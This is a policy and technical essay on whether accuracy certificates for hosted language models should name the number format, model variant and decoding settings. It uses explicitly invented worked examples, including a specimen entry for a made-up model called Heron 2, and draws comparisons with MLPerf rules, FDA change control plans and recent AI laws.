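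The argument no longer holds if the provider changes the configuration after calibration, because the new answers don't come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose the threshold is a score of 0.8, and quantization makes the model more confident in some of its errors. If the share of answers with a false claim scoring above 0.8 rises from 10% to 20%, twice as many answers will contain a false claim after filtering. The filtering step would not reveal this, since the software would still delete claims below 0.8.

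Changing the temperature can have the same effect without changing the weights. Suppose the score is the probability that the model gives a claim, and the claim's logit is 1 higher than that of its only rival. The probability is 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5, so the claim passes the threshold only at the lower temperature. Some systems instead measure confidence by asking the model several times and counting how many replies agree. At temperature zero the replies are nearly always identical, so almost every claim gets the highest score, whether true or false, and the filter stops working.

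Such a change voids the proof, though the failure rate may stay below 10%. If an assessor could show that the answers and scores were identical on 95% of questions, the limit on the failure rate would rise only from 10% to 15%. Long answers rarely stay identical after quantization, so the practical remedy is to recalibrate with the new configuration, as with the conformal sampling method in the first section.

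A calibrated limit can also fail when the mix of questions changes. Lazem and Teahan calibrated CERTA on equal numbers of cases to accept and cases to reject. When they changed that mix, the version with a single threshold could exceed its target disagreement rate, while the version with separate thresholds stayed within it.

### Combined changes

A provider may test 4-bit weights at temperature 0 and find no loss of accuracy, then test the 16-bit weights at temperature 1 and find an acceptable loss. Neither test measures the accuracy of 4-bit weights at temperature 1.

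On a question with two possible answers, the right one might score 1 point higher than the wrong one in the 16-bit model and 0.2 points higher after quantization.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 100% right | 73% right |
| 4-bit | 100% right | 55% right |

Quantization alone doesn't lower accuracy and sampling at temperature 1 alone lowers it by 27 percentage points, but together they lower it by 45. Greedy decoding hides the damage from quantization because the right answer still ranks first. Quantization can also do more harm under greedy decoding than under sampling. If it puts the wrong answer ahead by 0.2 logits, greedy decoding always gets the question wrong, while sampling at temperature 1 still gets it right 45% of the time.

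The effects of other pairs of changes also don't add up. In Fu and colleagues' tests, DoLa helped the original Llama-3.1-8B more than its 4-bit versions. If the separate effects had added up, the AWQ version with DoLa would have given 63.6% true answers, but it gave 60.8%. The gap is about 23 of 817 questions, so chance may account for some of it.

Eamaz and Soltanalian found a clearer case in GPT-2. They identified 50,623 weights in a binary version of its final layer whose signs they could reverse without changing any prediction in a fixed set of texts. None of these edits changed a prediction with an 8-bit cache, but some did with stronger cache compression, and only 38,783 left every prediction unchanged in all five cache formats. The researchers also rounded the cache's *keys*, which the model uses to find relevant earlier tokens, separately from its *values*, which hold the information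 it retrieves. The table shows how often GPT-2 then predicted the same next token as with a 16-bit cache.

| | 8-bit values | 4-bit values |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit keys | 99.2% | 95.8% |
| 4-bit keys | 85.1% | 84.4% |

Reducing the values to 4 bits lowers the score by 3.4 points with 8-bit keys but by only 0.7 points with 4-bit keys. The two mixed formats use the same amount of memory, but their scores differ by more than 10 points.

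Even the better mixed format isn't safe for every task. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) tested a cache with 8-bit keys and 4-bit values on finding a fact in a long text. Accuracy was 5% to 10%, compared with 39% to 66% at full precision, although the paper describes perplexity as robust to this format. In one trial, the model wrote a repetitive phrase about the history of mathematics instead of a project's code name. The paper's method avoids such failures by checking the approximation while the model runs and returning to more precise numbers when necessary. The low figures come from a version with those safeguards switched off, so they aren't typical of every cache in this format.

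An assessor can certify a combination of changes in two steps if the second step starts from the result of the first. For a 4-bit model run at temperature 1, the assessor first compares the 4-bit model with the 16-bit one, both at temperature 0, and then compares the 4-bit model at temperature 1 with itself at temperature 0. If both comparisons pass with a 1-point margin, the total loss is below 2 points, with at least 90% confidence. Comparing the final combination directly with the certified configuration takes only one test and keeps the margin at 1 point.

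The number of combinations grows quickly. Three number formats, four temperatures and two system prompts make 24 configurations, and testing each on 6,200 questions requires about 149,000 answers. Testing so many also makes it likely that one will pass by chance. If all 24 had lost as much accuracy as the margin allows, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 71%. To hold that risk to 5%, each test would need a stricter standard and about 13,700 questions.

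## Should a certificate name the number format, the variant and the decoding settings?

For a hosted model, the best certificate names a reference configuration, including the number format, variant and decoding settings, and a test that any change has to pass. The provider can then make harmless changes without losing the certificate. If the certificate named only the model, the provider could change everything else, and if it required every setting to stay fixed, it would lapse after any change. A certificate that covers a permitted range of settings also avoids both problems. Chip benchmarking and medical-device regulation already use similar rules.

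### Four designs and three changes

Suppose an assessor asks a 16-bit model 1,000 closed-book questions at temperature 0, and the model gets 600 right. The provider is considering three changes: rounding the model to FP8, raising the temperature to 0.7, and replacing the model with a distilled version. The results below are invented, though the losses from FP8 and temperature are in line with typical measurements. The last column shows the accuracy the assessor could certify for each version separately, at 95% confidence.

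| Version | Right answers | Claim its own test supports |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, temperature 0 | 600 | At least 57% right |
| FP8, temperature 0 | 598 | At least 57% right |
| 16-bit, temperature 0.7 | 580 | At least 55% right |
| FP8, temperature 0.7 | 575 | At least 54% right |
| Distilled, 16-bit, temperature 0 | 420 | At least 39% right |

The next table shows which claim the provider could make after each change without a new certificate. The change test allows a loss of up to 2 percentage points.

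| Design | FP8 | Temperature 0.7 | Distilled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name only | At least 57% | At least 57% | At least 57% |
| One exact configuration | None | None | None |
| Permitted range | At least 54% | At least 54% | None |
| Reference and change test | At least 55% | None | None |

With a *name-only* certificate, the provider can keep claiming 57% accuracy after the temperature change, although the evidence no longer supports the claim. It can also keep claiming 57% after switching to the distilled version, when the claim is almost certainly false. Even sending only a fifth of requests to the distilled version would reduce overall accuracy to about 56.4% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 42%), which is below the certified level.

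An *exact* certificate never covers an untested version. But customers would lose it after the switch to FP8, even though the model gave only two fewer right answers per 1,000. Under a strict reading, the certificate would also lapse with every update to the serving software.

A *range* certificate is based on the worst version in the range. The assessor has to test FP8 and temperature 0.7 together, since the combined effect of two changes isn't always the sum of their separate effects. Testing four versions doesn't require a stricter standard for each, because the claim is wrong only if the version that is truly the worst scores too high by luck, and its own test already limits that risk to 5%. Adding the distilled version to the range would lower the claim to 39%, even for customers of the full model.

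Testing only the ends of a temperature range can miss the worst setting. Suppose every question has two possible answers. On half the questions, the right answer scores 0.2 higher, and on the other half, the wrong one scores 2 higher. The model gets 50% right at temperature 0 and 33.5% at temperature 1, but only 30.8% at 0.5. As the temperature rises, the model first gets wrong some questions it had barely got right, and only later gets some of the others right by chance. A certificate for a temperature range should therefore list the temperatures tested instead of claiming to cover every temperature between them.

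A *change-test* certificate names a reference configuration and the largest acceptable loss. If the FP8 version lost 21 of the reference's right answers and gained 19, the 95% interval for its loss would reach 1.4 points, and it would pass. If the version at temperature 0.7 lost 60 and gained 40, its interval would reach 4.0 points, and it would fail. The provider has to compare every new version with the original reference. If it compared each version only with the previous one, five updates that each lowered accuracy by 1 point could all pass, leaving customers with a model 5 points less accurate than the reference.

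### What MLPerf requires

The basic argument for naming the configuration is that a test result applies only to what the assessor tested. Companies that sell AI chips have faced this problem in MLPerf Inference, a set of benchmarks for how fast hardware runs trained models. Rounding a model's numbers makes it faster, so competitors have a reason to round too far.

The *Submission Guidelines* for MLPerf Inference require entries in the "closed" division to reach 99% or 99.9% of the reference accuracy, depending on the task. Companies may quantize the model's weights but not alter them in any other way. Entries that break these rules can still compete in the "open" division. Dell Technologies, which submits results, explains that closed entries may use calibration for quantization but not retraining, and that open entries may use a different model if they report its accuracy.

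MLPerf's David Kanter told The Next Platform that the difficulty was supporting as many quantization schemes as possible. The organisers decided to let companies choose any number format, provided they disclose it and accuracy stays close to the original. AnandTech's *MLPerf Inference v1.0* reports that companies must declare the data types they used, such as 8-bit integers or 16-bit floating point.

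The closed division works like a change-test certificate. An FP8 version would qualify if it met the accuracy target. A distilled version has new weights, so it would have to enter the open division. A higher temperature would probably break another rule that Dell describes, which requires the model's output to be processed in a way equivalent to the reference.

A test of 1,000 questions is too small to certify a version against MLPerf's targets. The reference gets 60% of the questions right, so a version needs at least 594 right answers to meet the 99% target and 600 to meet the 99.9% target. The FP8 version gets 598, so it meets only the 99% target. An assessor would need about 6,900 questions to show with statistical confidence that a version with the FP8 version's flip rate loses less than 0.6 points on new questions. MLPerf avoids this problem because it only has to decide who qualifies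 for a contest and can compare scores on a fixed set of data, but a certificate has to hold for questions that customers haven't asked yet.

The targets also cover only accuracy. A language model could keep 99% of its right answers and still start inventing answers to questions it used to decline. A truthfulness certificate therefore needs a second margin for false answers.

### How much detail to record

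A bit width is not enough to identify a quantized model, because two 4-bit versions of the same model can lose different facts. MLPerf also requires more than a bit width, so companies have to submit a calibration document.

The entries can still be short. Qualcomm (2022) published its MLPerf results in a table with the precision, data set, target accuracy and achieved accuracy. One row lists RetinaNet, a model that finds objects in images, with 8-bit integers and an accuracy of 37.161. Qualcomm also names the software and its version, 1.7.1 for the closed entries and 1.8.0.73 for the open ones. A factuality score could be reported with the same columns.

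MLPerf's public claims leave out most of the technical detail. MLCommons, which runs the benchmarks, collects separate files that describe the system and its implementation, and its rules cover source code for replication and compliance tests. The sample claims in MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* are one sentence long. They give the company, score, benchmark, benchmark version and hardware, and they describe a result as "unverified" if MLCommons hasn't reviewed it. A truthfulness certificate could work the same way, with one sentence for customers and a full record for anyone who wants to check it.

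More people without technical training will probably rely on such claims. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), by a little-known group called The Box Commons, argues that evaluation results increasingly inform credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance. It asks the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to address evaluation for certification. For instance, an insurer who prices a policy from a model's error rate needs to know whether the insured company is running the tested version, and can't tell by reading a few answers.

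### Too many combinations and frequent updates

A provider that offers several number formats, temperatures and system prompts soon has dozens of configurations. If each needs its own certificate, the cost could discourage providers from seeking certification. This is a strong objection to exact certificates and also applies to a range certificate that covers many settings. A change test reduces the cost because the provider has to test only the versions it wants to serve.

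The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. It addresses this by letting manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their application to sell a device. Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, validate and implement them, and their possible effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one, according to a summary on Mondaq. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

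FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current version of this guidance. The National Law Review dates it to 18 August 2025 and the first version to 4 December 2024. The agency already called the first version final in a January 2025 webinar explaining the plans, *Final Guidance* (2025).

A provider could write such a plan for its language model. The plan would list FP8 and temperatures up to 0.7 as intended changes, describe the questions and the 2-point margin, and commit the provider to withdrawing any version that fails. It would not cover the distilled version, which would need a new certificate.

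The comparison has limits. The FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer uses it, but no public body does this for claims about a chatbot's accuracy. A medical device also has a stated purpose, such as finding tumours in scans, so the manufacturer knows which errors to look for. A general language model can answer questions on any subject, and a change that is harmless for one subject may cause errors in another, so the plan would have to state which kinds of question the provider will test after each change.

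The EU's AI Act, which also distinguishes between planned and unplanned changes, applies strict rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to describe known circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy. Neither article mentions number formats or temperature, but a provider that knows its 4-bit version makes more mistakes would have difficulty arguing that the number format isn't such a circumstance.

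A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that had planned and documented a switch to FP8 would therefore have a good case for keeping its assessment. It would have a much weaker case if it replaced the model with a distilled version and accuracy fell below the declared level.

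These duties don't apply yet. Another National Law Review article, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems, so Article 15 wouldn't require their providers to declare a hallucination rate.

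Frequent updates can also make a detailed certificate outdated before customers read it. In ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, the chief executive of Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification of AI, backs California's SB 813 because it avoids "freezing a single test into law". That is a good reason to keep the names of benchmarks and number formats out of legislation, but not out of a certificate, which a provider can replace at any time. A law could require providers to disclose "the configuration tested" and leave the list of fields to a standards body.

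A provider that updates its service every week would have to run 52 tests a year, which at 1,500 questions each would require 78,000 answers from the new versions. It can avoid grading most of them by first checking how many answers have changed. If a new version gives the same answer as the reference version to 990 of 1,000 questions, its accuracy on the 1,000 questions can't have fallen by more than 1 percentage point, whatever the right answers are. This works best for short answers at temperature 0, because long or randomly sampled answers often differ in wording.

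Weekly testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck, so a certificate should list every version the provider tested, including those that failed.

### Trade secrets

A provider may not want competitors to know how it runs a model. The number format affects how much memory and computation each answer needs, so knowing it could help competitors estimate the provider's costs. A long system prompt may also contain work that the provider doesn't want others to copy.

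Illinois lawmakers accepted this kind of concern in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which lets developers of the largest AI models remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, but the developer may insist that this happens on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

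A certificate could use the same arrangement. The public entry might read "number format: withheld as a trade secret, known to the assessor", which would tell customers that the assessor had tested one particular format. The provider would still have to tell the assessor about any change. But customers could not compare the certified format with the one another host uses, which matters most for open-weight models with several hosts.

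A provider can commit to its configuration without revealing it by publishing a *hash*, a short code that software computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. The provider writes its settings and the hash of its weights into a file and publishes the hash of that file. If a dispute arises later, the provider shows the file to the assessor, who can confirm that nobody has altered it.

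The file also needs a long random number. Suppose a competitor knew everything in the file except the number format, which has three possible values, and the temperature, which has 101 (0 to 1 in steps of 0.01). The competitor could compute all 303 hashes and see which one matched. Adding a long random number creates far too many possibilities to try.

A published hash proves which version the provider certified, but customers need secure hardware or one of the detection tests to verify that the servers are running it.

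Chip companies publish the number formats of their MLPerf entries even though they compete on speed, so a number format is not always a valuable secret. A blanket refusal to disclose it deserves some scepticism, and more than a refusal to publish a system prompt does.

### Small effects and false precision

The best argument that naming these settings is a distraction comes from Roig's measurements, in which document length and choice of model mattered much more than temperature. A certificate that gave the temperature but not the length of the test documents would omit the more important fact.

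The certificate should state the document length as part of the kind of question it covers. But temperature still matters, partly because some models are far more sensitive to it than the median. Even a typical effect can decide whether a model qualifies. In the example, the drop from 600 to 580 right answers is only 2 points, but the model would no longer qualify for a 57% certificate.

A certificate should prioritize the settings that change accuracy most. The model variant comes first, because a smaller model can lose tens of points. The system prompt and reasoning effort are also high priorities, since an instruction to admit ignorance can change how often a model guesses. For a 4-bit model, the certificate should give the full rounding method. The difference between 16 bits and FP8 is usually small, but naming the format takes only a few characters, so it is worth including.

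A long list of settings can also make a result look more exact than it is. If a certificate gives the temperature, the chip and the software build, readers may assume that anyone who copies these settings will get the same score. Roig got different fabrication rates for one model on two servers with the same hardware, so a single figure from either would have misled readers, even with every setting listed.

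The answer is to report the uncertainty along with the settings. NIST proposes a statistical method for this in a publication numbered AI 800-3, and demonstrates it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method uses generalised linear mixed models, which estimate how able each model is and how hard each question is. In a simple version,

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i - d_j$$

where *p* is the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly, *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question with a difficulty of 0, and a 27% chance with a difficulty of 2.

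Because the method estimates how much the questions differ in difficulty, it can also estimate how much the score would change with a new set of questions. NIST reports that the method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. However, it can't correct for a setting that nobody varied. If every run used the same server, the calculated uncertainty would leave out differences between servers, so the assessor should restart the model on several machines and report how much the scores vary.

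Even carefully measured laboratory scores may also be a poor guide to how well a system works in practice. Princeton researchers raise this concern in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on their work on the reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. A certificate for short factual questions should not claim anything about an agent that uses the same model.

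### Rules on reporting

Several public bodies are working on how evaluators should report such results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has drafted AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. The centre writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. It took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and intends the practices to be voluntary.

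NIST (2026) also asked for comments, until 6 October, on a wider evaluation framework called TEVV-Athlon. It invited responses from people who write evaluation reports and from people who use them, including business decision-makers and procurement specialists. Buyers could have asked for a standard list of configuration fields in their comments.

In July 2026, an international network of AI measurement bodies published a best-practice document for automated evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). It leaves out most questions specific to AI agents. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so others must still decide whether a result for one configuration applies to another.

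The new state laws focus on catastrophic risks and auditors, and require little about configurations. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The report covers the release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments. The required items do not include a number format, a temperature or an accuracy score.

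The Illinois law has large developers explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a model is substantially modified. A developer could reasonably decide that converting the model to FP8 or changing its temperature doesn't count. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it might not cover a distilled version, since a small student model could need far fewer. It defines a developer as someone who trains such a model or starts its training. A hosting company that rounds the weights of another company's open model is therefore not a developer, even though it chooses the number format its customers get.

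California's SB 813, one of two related laws passed in September 2026, creates a state designation for independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. The law's text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to state the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. It refers to AI systems or models "in operation", which could encourage assessors to test the version that customers use, but it doesn't require them to name the configuration. No company has to hire such an organisation. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, describes it as a voluntary and flexible framework.

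An early draft of SB 813 would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its certified model injured someone. A court might then have had to decide whether a 4-bit copy was still the certified model. That question became much less important when lawmakers removed the presumption. In the final version, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle a case.

California's other law, AB 1405, sets rules for AI auditors, who have to register with the state from 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors have to report the scope, results and limitations of an audit, including any important gaps in their access to systems or information. An auditor who needed the number format and couldn't get it would have to disclose that gap. But the law covers only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so it wouldn't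 normally apply to a test of a chatbot's factual accuracy.

Developers could add the missing fields to documents they already publish, such as system cards, which Illinois accepts in place of a separate transparency report. The labels in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 leave out the number format and the temperature. A few more columns next to the factuality scores would show which configuration produced them.

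### A specimen entry

The entry below is for an invented model, Heron 2, and uses the results from the example. An assessor would fill in only the fields the chosen design needs.

| Field | Entry | Designs that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Heron 2 | All four |
| Kind of question | Short closed-book questions in English about companies and public institutions, drawn at random from a list of 40,000 | All four |
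| Scorer | Two human graders; "I don't know" counts as neither right nor wrong | All four |
| Result | 600 right, 250 wrong and 150 abstentions out of 1,000 | All four |
| Certified claim | At least 57% right, at 95% confidence (54% for the permitted range) | All four |
| Test date and expiry | 1 October 2026; valid for one year | All four |
| Variant and weights | Full model, not distilled; the assessor holds the hash of the weights | Exact, range, change test |
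| Number format | 16 bits (BF16) for weights, activations and cache | Exact, range, change test |
| Rounding method | None; a 4-bit version would list its method, clipping, rotation and calibration text | Exact, range, change test |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0; no repetition penalty or factuality-oriented decoding; at most 300 tokens per reply | Exact, range, change test |
| Reasoning effort | Not applicable | Exact, range, change test |
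| System prompt | "Answer briefly. If you do not know the answer, say so." | Exact, range, change test |
| Software and hardware | vLLM, build of 15 September 2026, on H200 chips; three restarts gave 596, 600 and 603 right answers | Exact, range, change test |
| Routing | The provider sends no requests to any other model | Exact, range, change test |
| Permitted range | BF16 or FP8, at temperature 0 or 0.7; the worst of the four versions got 575 right | Range |
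| Change test | Same questions to the reference and the new version; the 95% intervals must rule out a loss of 2 points in right answers and a rise of 2 points in wrong ones | Change test |
| Changes that need a new certificate | Retrained or replaced weights, including any distilled version, and a new system prompt | Range, change test |
| Log: FP8 | Passed with 598 right and 251 wrong; the intervals reach a loss of 1.4 points and a rise of 1.2 | Change test |
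| Log: temperature 0.7 | Failed with 580 right and 260 wrong; the intervals reach a loss of 4.0 points and a rise of 2.6 | Change test |
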